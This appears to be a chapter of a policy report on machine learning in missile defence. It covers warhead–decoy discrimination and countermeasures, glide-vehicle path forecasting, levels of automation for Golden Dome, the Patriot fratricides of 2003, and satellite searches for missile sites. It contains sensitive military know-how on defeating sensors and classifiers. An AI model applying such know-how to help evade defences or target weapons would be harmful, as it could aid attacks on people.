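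If that is right, no classifier can help, however much training it gets. It will label the same share of balloons as warheads whether or not they have a warhead inside, because the signals are the same. To engage 90% of the warheads in the example, the defence would also have to engage 90% of the decoys, which makes 99 objects in all. Its 44 interceptors, fired two at each object, would cover only 22 objects, including on average two of the ten warheads.

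The attacker can also make every object different, which would leave no typical decoy to train a model on. The American Physical Society describes varying the objects' shapes, coatings and balance so that they differ in radar cross-section, apparent temperature and motion.

The infrared simulation shows how much depends on such choices. Zhang and colleagues gave their warhead a starting temperature of 290 to 310 kelvin (17 to 37°C) and their balloon 200 to 300 kelvin. They also made the warhead's surface radiate heat almost twice as readily as the balloon's. A classifier can use these differences, but the researchers chose them, and a real attacker could change them with a different coating or a small heater. None of the simulation's five classes was a warhead inside a balloon.

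Some countermeasures instead make the warhead harder for sensors to detect. *Countermeasures* proposes covering the warhead with a shroud cooled by liquid nitrogen, which would cut its infrared emission by a factor of at least a million. The kill vehicle would then probably detect the warhead too late to steer into it.

Jammers can also fake micro-Doppler signatures. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes jammers that record a radar's signal and send back altered copies, including some that imitate the small shifts caused by a rotating or vibrating object.

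A nuclear explosion in space would be a cruder countermeasure. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 km across. The large US tracking radars could not follow objects in or behind it. In US research in 1963, much smaller and thinner clouds made the apparent radar cross-section of objects vary by a factor of 10,000. A classifier that relied on radar cross-section would have almost no usable data.

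Timing also favours the attacker, because the defence has to choose its sensors years in advance and the attacker can then design decoys against them. *Countermeasures* adds that the defence has to work the first time anyone uses it.

### What defenders reply

The Missile Defense Agency disputed the first edition of the American Physical Society's study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Defenders of the system make two main technical arguments.

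Critics of *Countermeasures* argued that good countermeasures are harder to build than physicists suppose. They objected that the study put no upper limit on the attacker's skill and assumed that anyone who could build a nuclear-armed ICBM could also design, test and deploy decoys. The Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* sets out the study's assumptions: the attacker can build a multi-stage missile that can carry 1,000 kg and hit a large city, a nuclear warhead light enough to fly on it, and a shell that protects the warhead from the heat of re-entry. It argues that a state able to do all that can also build effective countermeasures.

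The critics have a point about decoys that have to imitate a warhead, since the attacker might need to test those in flight. But the American Physical Society thinks that an attacker might be able to test a balloon around a warhead adequately on the ground, where nobody could observe it. What North Korea has developed is not public, but it has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, and the debris would look much like a warhead on radar. The argument that countermeasures are hard to develop hardly applies to Russia and China, because US intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that both countries had already been working on them for decades.

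Several sensors are harder to fool than one. A balloon that deceives a radar also has to deceive infrared sensors, from different directions and for many minutes. Machine learning could be valuable for combining the sensors' data, since it can detect a slight mismatch between two kinds of data that neither would reveal alone.

In 2012 the National Research Council recommended a system in which X-band radars (8 to 12 GHz) and infrared sensors would together watch incoming objects for long periods, and the kill vehicle would receive updates in flight. The defence would fire one interceptor, check the result, and fire again if necessary. The American Physical Society accepts that such a system could tell warheads from decoys better than the present one.

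Machine learning cannot make up for missing measurements, and American sensors are limited. To save money, the United States designed its main discrimination radar, in Alaska, for the S-band, which has longer wavelengths than the X-band. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) notes that X-band could give about three times better range resolution, so it could separate features a third as far apart. The United States has an X-band radar on a floating platform, but the Navy would have to move it into position in advance, and its view is too narrow to observe several missiles at once. Current kill vehicles can receive and use little data from other sensors after they separate from their rockets.

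Defenders also hope for better data and more shots. The next US interceptor will carry several kill vehicles so that each rocket can engage several objects, which helps even when the defence struggles to tell warheads from decoys. The Pentagon plans to deploy 21 of these interceptors. Lockheed Martin says in *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) that it uses AI to speed up the interceptor's design and check its software. The company still only "aims" to add learning from flight and sensor data, and it makes no claim in the article about telling warheads from decoys.

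### What flight tests have included

Flight tests could settle part of this argument but have hardly addressed it. The present kill vehicle compares what its infrared sensors detect with stored information about how the warhead is expected to look. When tests have included decoys, the designers made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the difference into the interceptor beforehand. Success under those conditions shows that the kill vehicle can apply a rule it has been given, but not that it could work out the rule itself.

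No intercept test up to 2018 included realistic decoys, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019). The American Physical Society found that, as of 2021, tests had still not included complex countermeasures. Only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM, and none involved several attacking missiles at once. Testers timed every successful intercept so that the Sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.

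The Pentagon's testing office nevertheless says the full system has shown it can stop a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures". This is compatible with the physicists' criticism, because "simple" excludes most of the countermeasures they worry about.

Twenty tests in about 25 years are also far too few to train a classifier or measure a low error rate. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, so there will never be thousands. The Missile Defense Agency therefore depends on simulation, but the Pentagon's testing office judged in 2021 that the agency's simulations lagged behind realistic threats, including in how they represented countermeasures and debris. A network trained on those simulations would have the same gaps.

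*Countermeasures* made the most useful proposal in 2000. It recommended that an independent team build the best decoys a new missile state could be expected to have, and that the defence be tested against them in flight without prior information about their characteristics. A proper test of a learned classifier would work the same way. There is no public sign that the United States has run such a test.

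### Following a glide vehicle

A glide vehicle is a hypersonic weapon that a rocket carries up and releases to glide through the upper atmosphere. The official report excerpted in USNI News' *Report to Congress Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) describes US satellites and interceptors in development that "may be able to defend" against such weapons. The American Physical Society left glide vehicles out of its calculations because it considered ordinary ICBM warheads hard enough to defend against.

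The calculation that predicts a ballistic warhead's path fails for a glider, because it depends on gravity being almost the only force acting on the warhead. A glider also gets lift from the air, and it can change the size and direction of that lift by tilting. Two gliders with the same position and speed may therefore end up hundreds of kilometres apart.

Suppose a glider flies at 3 km per second and turns with a sideways acceleration of 1 g, or about 10 metres per second squared. If the defence assumes it will fly straight, the predicted position will be off by about ½ × 10 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, which is 500 metres after ten seconds and 18 km after a minute. An interceptor that needs a minute to reach the predicted meeting point could easily arrive too far from the glider to correct its course.

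A sequence model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a series. To forecast a glider's path, engineers would give it the recent track, such as position, height and speed at each second. The network keeps a running summary of the vehicle's motion, for example that it has begun to bank left and is losing height. It uses this summary to predict the next position, adds the prediction to the track and repeats, so early errors carry forward into later steps. Another design predicts the whole path at once, or several possible paths with a probability for each. Several paths are more useful for deciding where to send interceptors.

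Such a model can predict a glider's path much more accurately than a straight-line forecast, as long as the glider continues its manoeuvre. If the model estimates the turning acceleration to within 0.1 g, the error after a minute falls from 18 km to 1.8 km. But if the glider reverses its turn just after the forecast, the error is 36 km, twice that of a straight-line forecast. An attacker can cause such errors by programming a glider to fly differently from the usual patterns the model has learned.

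Armed forces keep the tracks of real glide weapons secret, so academic researchers generally have to train and test their forecasting models on simulated flights. No error figure for a machine-learning forecast of a real glide weapon's path appears to be public. An average error means little unless the researchers also state how far ahead the model was forecasting. The average can also hide large errors on the few flights with an unexpected turn, which are the ones an attacker would choose.

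Frequent new measurements of the glider help more than a better forecast, because they shorten the time over which its path must be predicted. An interceptor based near the place it defends may need a prediction only ten or twenty seconds ahead. Even if the glider fully reverses its turn in that time, it will be only 1 to 4 km from its predicted position. However, such an interceptor can protect only a small area.

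## How much of a missile defence can be left to automation?

The less time there is between detecting a missile and firing at it, the less time anyone has to check what the defence's computers recommend. The United States faces this problem with Golden Dome, the national shield against air and missile attack that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. The general in charge wants operators to be able to choose how much to automate, up to everything. How much they could safely automate depends on which part of the shield is firing, because they would have seconds to decide with some parts and many minutes with others.

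### What the Pentagon plans to build

Trump's order called for a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, described a much smaller first step, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 he plans to connect weapons and sensors that the armed forces already own, to defend against a "rogue" state such as North Korea or a surprise strike meant to kill US leaders before they could respond. By 2035 he plans to add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons and new sensors. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official gave the summer of 2028 as the target for the first working version.

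Guetlein has presented Golden Dome's design only in classified briefings, and he defended the secrecy in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* as protection from adversaries. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* infers that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska, some Patriot and THAAD batteries, and extra protection for Washington and the headquarters of the nuclear forces. That is a guess, but it fits Guetlein's description.

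Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but it priced a shield that would fully carry out Trump's order, and Guetlein says he is building something else. The budget office's figure is still about three times as high per year, at $60 billion against roughly $18 billion. Outsiders can't easily explain the gap, because the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on the design.

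Congress has so far provided between $23 billion and $25 billion, depending on the source, or about an eighth of Guetlein's estimate. For the 2027 budget year the Pentagon requested $398 million in ordinary annual funds and another $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate majority pass a budget bill without the other party's votes. On 18 November 2026 the majority leader, John Thune, said it was still an "open question" whether his party had the votes for the wider defence package (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*). Democrats take over the Senate in the new year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises a draft bill that would provide $9.4 billion in ordinary funds instead. Guetlein warned in August that the funding dispute put Golden Dome at risk. But in the week of Thune's remark Marcia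 Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said she was not worried about the delay, because the programme had already committed its earlier money to contracts.

The least certain part of the design is a layer of interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines burn. Trump's order said the shield "shall" include them. In April 2026 Guetlein told Congress he would not produce them unless they proved affordable in large numbers, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026). Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute explains the difficulty in the same article: satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, so only a few would be within range of a likely launch site at any moment.

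Twelve companies entered a prize competition with four rounds of tests, and Guetlein says he will decide about production only after the fourth. In August he expected all twelve to continue, but the Pentagon has since dropped several from parts of the competition, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX and two others were cut from the work on satellite control software, though SpaceX is still competing to build the hardware. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

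### The tasks for AI

At a symposium in Alabama on 11 August 2026, Guetlein listed the tasks he wants AI to do, from combining the sensor data to checking whether an interceptor hit (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026).

Combining the data is hard because Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Aegis system each have their own radars and weapons, and Golden Dome would join them to satellites and to commercial, civil and allied sensors. Software has to work out which detections come from the same object. The defence wastes interceptors if the software counts one missile as two, and lets a missile through without firing at it if the software counts two as one.

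The software also has to choose an interceptor for each threat. Suppose battery A has a 90% chance of stopping missile 1 and an 80% chance of stopping missile 2, while battery B has chances of 85% and 20%. Assigning A to missile 2 and B to missile 1 stops 1.65 missiles on average, compared with 1.1 if A is assigned to missile 1, the target it is best at, and B to missile 2. With ten interceptors and ten missiles, there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair them, far too many for a person to compare. Ordinary optimisation software can find the best pairing without machine learning, but it needs good estimates of the probabilities, which depend on recognising what each object is.

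Closing the fire-control loop means sending the interceptor fresh measurements of its target so that it can correct its course in flight. After the engagement, software has to determine whether the target was destroyed. If it wrongly reports a hit, nobody fires again at the surviving target, while the opposite error leads the defence to fire more interceptors at debris.

A command-and-control network would carry out these tasks across the separate systems. Guetlein calls it a "glue layer" on top of existing systems, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* (2026). Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who heads the Army's space and missile defence command, described the aim as "any sensor, best shooter" in Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). A battery could then fire at a missile that its own radar had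 not detected, so its crew would have to trust data from other sensors.

The programme held its first large tests of this network in 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said the tests were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons, over longer distances than before. Holmes said in November that the network had "passed with flying colors". But the Pentagon has not published how many targets the tests included, how often the software chose wrongly, or whether a person approved its choices. Without these details, the tests are evidence that the programme has working software, but they give very little basis for judging how much anyone should let it decide.

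The roles of the people who would supervise the software aren't settled yet either. In October 2026 the task force preparing Golden Dome for use was still planning how to divide the work among its three main operations centres, two in Colorado and one in Florida, according to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*.

### Approving a shot and stopping one

Guetlein wants operators to choose the level of automation, "from none to fully automated". He expects them to choose more automation as a fight speeds up, because events will move too fast for people to follow. According to Breaking Defense, Holmes has described a more modest role, in which AI sorts large amounts of data and quickly presents options to decision-makers. The same system can fill either role, depending on the level of automation chosen.

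The programme has not published its settings. Military engineers commonly distinguish at least the four in this table.

| Setting | What the software does | What the operator does | What happens if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | Displays data | Chooses the target and interceptor, and fires | No shot |
| Approval | Recommends a target and interceptor | Approves each shot | No shot |
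| Supervision | Chooses and fires | Watches, and can stop a shot | The shot goes ahead |
| Full automation | Chooses and fires | Switches the system on beforehand | The shot goes ahead |

Approval and supervision can look almost the same when the operator has time to consider every target, but they lead to different results when there are too many. Suppose 20 objects appear, the defence has one minute to fire, and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each one, so the operator can judge only six. If every shot needs approval, the defence doesn't fire at the other 14, and any real warheads among them get through. If the operator only supervises, the software fires at those 14 without anyone having checked them.

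An officer could also approve a plan instead of approving each shot separately, for example by authorising the system to fire at every object on a list for the next ten minutes. A person would then remain responsible for the decision to defend, while the computer paired interceptors with targets, which it does better than a person, but this works only if the officer has time to read the plan.

### Seconds in the boost phase, minutes in midcourse

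For a boost-phase defence, the time available for a decision is what remains of the missile's burn after detection and the interceptor's flight:

decision time = burn time − detection time − distance ÷ interceptor speed.

The American Physical Society estimates that North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds. Satellites and forward radars should report a launch within a minute. If an orbiting interceptor is 400 km from the point where it would meet the missile and averages 4 km per second, it needs 100 seconds to get there, which leaves ten seconds to decide whether to fire it.

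| Time after ignition | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The missile's engines ignite |
| 60 seconds | Sensors have reported the launch |
| 60 to 70 seconds | A person or a computer decides whether to fire |
| 70 seconds | The interceptor leaves its satellite |
| 170 seconds | The engines burn out, and the interceptor must have arrived |
| From about 3 minutes | Midcourse begins and lasts at least 20 minutes |

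The older, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and the same calculation gives about two minutes to decide. So the need for a decision within seconds comes mainly from solid-fuelled missiles, which North Korea is moving towards.

Adding satellites can allow more time for a human decision. Without a pause for that decision, the interceptor in this example could fly for 110 seconds and reach 440 km. If a person takes 30 seconds, it can reach only 320 km. The area each satellite covers is proportional to the square of that distance, so the constellation would need about 1.9 times as many satellites. Allowing a full minute would require nearly five times as many. The actual increases would be larger, because an interceptor also has to descend from its orbit. Since Guetlein already doubts that the interceptors are affordable, the programme would be under strong pressure to save money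 by leaving the person out of the decision.

It is also hard to judge what the missile is at ten seconds. It may be a space launch, and the last seconds of burning can add thousands of kilometres to its range, so the computer can't yet calculate where it will land. A person who approved the shot at that point would have little to go on except the computer's classification. In practice an officer would have to decide beforehand, for example by authorising the system during a crisis to destroy any large missile that rises from a certain area. A human would still be making the decision, but before anyone had observed the missiles it covers.

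The midcourse phase gives operators time to look at the track, consult, and choose how many interceptors to fire. They can also use the time to save interceptors. The present US system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, or 55%. If operators fire four interceptors at one warhead and each has an independent 55% chance of hitting, they destroy the warhead about 96% of the time. If they fire two, check the result, and fire two more only if both missed, they have the same 96% chance but use 2.4 interceptors on average. This requires enough time to fire the second pair and a correct assessment of whether the first pair missed.

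The case for letting a computer authorise the shot is much weaker in midcourse, although a large attack with many decoys could still give operators more objects than they can judge. Operators also can't supervise the last few seconds of the interceptor's flight, when the kill vehicle's own software makes the final choice of target.

If the 2028 version consists mostly of existing systems, it won't include the weapon that most needs full automation, which may never be built. But that version is also meant to stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders. If a submarine fired from near the coast, Patriot and THAAD batteries would have to act quickly, close to some of the country's busiest civilian airspace. Patriot has already been tested in crowded airspace.

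### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system of radars and ground-launched missiles that defends an area against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had roughly a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. They fired, killing both airmen.

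On 2 April, Patriot software showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a headquarters told a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It judged the system a success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable. The board traced the aircraft losses to several faults. Electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked poorly, a problem seen in exercises before the war. Batteries also received too little information from other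 units about which aircraft were nearby.

The board's remaining criticism was that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The board thought this suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had designed the system for, but not a war with nine missile attacks and 41,000 allied flights. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

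A very reliable system could still kill its own side because it had so many chances to make a mistake. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot units. If every flight had passed every unit, there would have been 2.46 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. The true number of encounters was smaller, but the board also put it in the millions.

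Requiring a person to approve shots, rather than only supervise them, is a useful safeguard when that person can check the software against something else, or at least has a reason to wait. People did choose to fire on the Tornado, but they had a minute to decide, a wrong classification on the screen and almost no independent information, and people tend to accept a machine's output in such conditions. A requirement to approve the shot might well have saved the F/A-18's pilot, because the order was only to get ready.

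Guetlein would turn up the automation when the fight speeds up, but the board's findings suggest that operators should also consider how many friendly or civilian objects are in view for every hostile one. Automatic fire may be the best choice in a mass missile attack with aircraft grounded, but it would be dangerous with a few missiles and many airliners in the sky, however fast the missiles were.

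### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in US weapons, does not require a person to approve every shot. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no single level, and what is appropriate can depend on the weapon, the target and the surroundings.

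Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator action. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. Golden Dome would therefore count as autonomous under the supervision and full-automation settings in the table. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator selects each target, even when software finds the target and guides the interceptor.

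Developers must test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. Operators need a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in an urgent case.

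Weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from that review if an operator supervises them. A Patriot battery protecting an airfield easily qualifies. An interceptor that leaves orbit to destroy a missile over another country does not look like local defence, and a fully automatic setting has no supervising operator. On a plain reading, both would need the review. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly how it classifies Golden Dome or whether a review has taken place.

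### The price of a mistake

Supporters of automatic fire can argue that a mistaken interception does little harm. There is nobody aboard a ballistic missile, the interceptor carries no nuclear warhead, and a warhead that gets through could destroy a city. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a real warhead, *L* the loss that firing would prevent if it is, and *M* the loss from firing at something harmless. Firing makes sense when

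*pL* > (1 − *p*)*M*.

If *L* is a thousand times *M*, the defence should fire at anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a warhead. This reasoning is sound during a confirmed attack over an empty ocean. A person who hesitated over every object could do much more harm than a computer that sometimes fired at debris.

The argument is weaker when *M* is large. In February 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failing American spy satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor. If an automatic system made the same shot by mistake, it could destroy another state's satellite, leave debris in orbit and look like a deliberate attack. Mistaken Patriot launches killed three people in 2003. A Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16 that year, and the pilot, believing he was under attack, fired at the radar.

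The main worry with automating a boost-phase defence is that it might fire at a space launch. Suppose the system tracks 100 foreign space launches a year, some of them carrying astronauts, and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. If left in automatic mode, it would fire at a harmless rocket about once every ten years. No state has ever attacked the United States with a ballistic missile, so the system could easily destroy several space launches before it faced a real attack. Switching on automatic fire only in a crisis would greatly reduce the chances for error, but any error would then come when the other government was most likely to see it as an act of war.

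Wasted interceptors matter too, because an attacker who knows the software fires readily can send cheap objects to use up the current 44 interceptors. Guetlein told senators that the United States can't go on firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at much cheaper threats. Commanders have to set the classifier's threshold before an attack, whatever the level of automation.

The appropriate level of automation differs between layers of the defence. Software can safely pair interceptors with targets in every phase, because people do it badly and a commander can still withhold permission to fire. In midcourse, the commander usually has time to make that decision. Patriot and THAAD batteries may need to fire automatically against a fast ballistic attack, but the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track, so they would also need a second sensor to confirm that the missile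 exists. Automatic fire is hardest to justify in the boost phase, where the time to decide is shortest and mistakes are most serious.

### Recording what the software considered

After an automatic shot, investigators have to find out why the software selected it, and ordinary logs may not show this. *Decisions without deciders*, a 2026 article in The Space Review, points out that logs record what a system did but rarely which alternatives it scored and rejected, or on whose authority it acted.

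The article proposes that military systems keep three kinds of record. One would contain what the system observed and how confident it was, so that a reviewer could tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad data. Another would list the available options and their scores. The third would identify the model version in use, because engineers retrain models and adjust thresholds. The Pentagon would write these requirements into contracts and check that the software met them before accepting it. It would also name in advance an official who could overrule the system in an emergency and answer for its choices.

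For the Tornado, such a record would have contained the score for "radar-seeking missile", the score for "aircraft", and the failed identification signal. Investigators could then have tested whether a different threshold would have saved the crew, and how many more missiles the system would have missed as a result. The record should be easy to make when the software already calculates the scores. It would not show why a neural network gave an object a high score, but engineers could feed the same data into the same version of the model and look for the cause. The article warns against the easier solution of having a second model write an explanation afterwards, because that explanation may be plausible but false.

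The Space Review also argues that Directive 3000.09 does not cover many important decisions, such as which users keep their satellite links when capacity is short. In Golden Dome, software that allocated radar time or a communication link to one region could leave another undefended without selecting a target. The directive's rules on selecting and engaging targets would not obviously apply, even though that choice could determine which city an interceptor protected.

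Better records would not stop a mistaken shot, and the Pentagon would probably keep them as secret as the rest of the programme. They would be most useful if independent testers could examine them before 2028, while the software's thresholds are still easy to change. The tests at White Sands were a good opportunity to start collecting them, but the Pentagon has not said whether it did.

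## How does machine learning search for mobile launchers on land?

Missile defence can act only after a launch, but the US military has also paid for research on finding missiles earlier, while their launchers are still on the road or in hiding. Stewart (2018) revealed part of this work in a June 2018 Reuters report, *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program*. He drew on budget documents and more than half a dozen sources, some of them US officials who spoke anonymously.

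The sources described several classified programmes. Researchers wanted software to anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile by recognising the preparations in satellite images and other data, and to track mobile launchers so that US forces could attack them. A pilot project concentrated on North Korea, and budget documents mentioned plans to extend the launcher programme to China, Russia, Iran and terrorist groups. The Trump administration proposed to more than triple the budget of one programme, to $83 million.

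One official said the military was already testing an early prototype for tracking launchers. The project built on technology from companies financed by In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture capital fund. It looked for patterns and anomalies in the agencies' data, which included images from radar that can penetrate storms and foliage.

Some officials thought parts of the work could be usable in the early 2020s. There appears to be no public record of whether they were, or of how accurate the prototype was. The Pentagon has been more open about Project Maven, which began by recognising objects in drone video. Outsiders have to judge the search for nuclear launchers from university research with commercial satellite images and from US plans for radar satellites that track vehicles.

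### Searching south-east China for missile sites

The University of Missouri has published unusually detailed accounts of such a search. Its researchers looked for Chinese surface-to-air missile sites in commercial images of about 90,000 square km of the south-east coast, an area the size of Portugal. Curt Davis, who worked on this search and the university's other one, told SpaceNews that most earlier studies he had seen were experiments on limited datasets.

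Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, cut the images into 19.6 million square tiles. The tiles overlapped, so a site cut off by the edge of one tile would appear whole in another. A neural network scored each tile by how closely it resembled known missile sites. For every site in the training data, the researchers had added four tiles from 5 km to the north, south, east and west, which taught the network to tell a site from the ordinary countryside around it.

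A real site tends to get high scores in many overlapping tiles, so the software grouped neighbouring hits and added up their scores. This left about 2,100 candidates, which covered 0.15% of the area. Four people with no experience of analysing satellite images then checked them. They took 42 minutes on average, or little more than a second per candidate. Marcum and colleagues reported that this was 81 times faster than a conventional search by eye and nearly as accurate.

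Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched the same area with a better network in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*. They trained it on 101 Chinese sites outside the area, and it flagged 354 possible missile sites. Separate detectors for launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of vehicles then examined each place in finer detail. A small second network used the results from within 150 m to classify the place as a missile site or not.

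| Method, before any human check | Known sites found (of 16) | False candidates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | 16 | about 2,080 | 0.8% |
| 2020 network | 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
| 2020 network plus the parts of a site, set to miss nothing | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| The same, set to balance misses and false candidates | 15 | 11 | 58% |

Looking for the parts of a site removed almost 90% of the false candidates without losing a known site. But the researchers tried more than 200 combinations of detectors and settings and reported the best ones. With only 16 sites to find, some of the improvement may be luck. They also measured recall only against known sites, including two that the 2017 search had discovered, so the figure doesn't account for sites that nobody has found.

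### Why vehicles are harder to find than sites

An air-defence site typically has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, often with a road connecting them. The pattern is a few hundred metres across and stays in place for years, so even an old image can show it. The network can also recognise an empty site. Marcum and colleagues counted places as sites even when the launchers were away, because crews routinely move them. Finding a site therefore doesn't establish that a missile is there.

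A launcher is much smaller. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, estimated from photographs that the launcher for China's DF-31 long-range missile is 18 m long and 2.5 m wide. It would cover about 45 pixels in an image with one-metre pixels. Its size and its loaded weight of about 56 tonnes are near the limits for ordinary Chinese lorries, which suggests to Li that China made the missile smaller to fit standard roads. From above, it may look much like a large articulated lorry, which is a far more common vehicle.

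Detectors can recognise vehicles well in tests. A detector that Cannaday and colleagues trained on launcher vehicles recognised 99.7% of them and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the image tiles without one. It recognised 97.5% of the launcher vehicles when the other tiles included missiles and empty launch pads. But these were air-defence launchers at known sites, and their crews had often parked them in the open on a launch pad.

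Even an error rate of 0.6% is far too high for a wide search. The launcher detector used tiles 32 m across. If neighbouring tiles overlap by half, 10,000 square km contains about 39 million tiles, and the detector would wrongly flag about 240,000 of them. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more launchers. Cannaday and colleagues warn that so many errors lead to "error fatigue", in which analysts tire of the software's mistakes and stop trusting it.

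Tests on radar images are also easier than real searches. Researchers have long used MSTAR, a set of airborne radar images from the 1990s that shows 15 types of target, such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. Marcum and colleagues cite a program that classified these targets with 96% accuracy. In those images someone has already found the vehicle, and the program only has to identify its type. Finding vehicles in a radar image of a wide area is still difficult, especially when several are parked close together. No published test appears to measure how well any detector finds nuclear missile launchers whose crews are trying to hide them.

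### Eighteen launchers among a hundred false hits

Suppose a search covers 100,000 tiles, 20 of which contain a launcher. A detector with 90% recall finds 18 of the launchers. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the remaining tiles, it also produces about 100 false hits, so precision is about 15%. With nearly 20 million tiles, as in the Missouri searches, the same detector would produce about 20,000 false hits.

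William Roberts directed work on AI at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. He told Stewart that commercial image recognition is good enough if it is half right, but that his agency "can't be wrong". With a precision of 15%, most flagged tiles are false alarms, so the agency needs more evidence before anyone acts on them.

The next step is to compare each candidate with other data. A radar image may show whether a large metal object is under a net. Intercepted radio signals may come from the same place. Movement patterns help too, for instance if a convoy left a known missile base the night before and stopped nearby.

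Suppose a radar check confirms 90% of the real launchers and only 5% of the false hits. That leaves about 16 real launchers and 5 false hits, and precision rises to 76%. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by the share of real launchers it confirms, divided by the share of false hits it confirms. Here that ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18.

Each check also loses some real launchers. After two checks, 16 of the original 20 remain, and a third would probably lose another one or two. The checks must also make different mistakes, as with two warning satellites, but a full-size metal dummy could pass both.

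The software then ranks the remaining candidates and sends the best to an analyst, or directs another satellite or a drone to take a closer look. If one analyst spent a minute on each of the original 118 hits, the review would take about two hours. That is fast enough for a missile site, but a mobile launcher could be 80 km away by then.

### How quickly a sighting goes stale

A launcher moving at speed *v* can be anywhere within a circle of area π(*vt*)² after time *t*. The table assumes a speed of 40 km/h and uses Li's figure for China's average road density in the early 2000s, 0.17 km of standard road per square km. The last column gives the number of false hits if the searcher photographs the whole circle again, cuts the image into non-overlapping tiles 300 m across, and uses a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them.

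| Time since the sighting | Area to search | Roads in that area | False hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 square km | 24 km | about 2 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 square km | 210 km | 14 |
| 1 hour | 5,000 square km | 850 km | 56 |
| 2 hours | 20,000 square km | 3,400 km | 220 |

These are upper limits, because roads bend and crews stop. Still, shortening the time between looks, which satellite operators call revisit time, from an hour to ten minutes makes the area 36 times smaller. Engineers would have to cut the detector's false-positive rate by a factor of 36 to get the same reduction in false hits.

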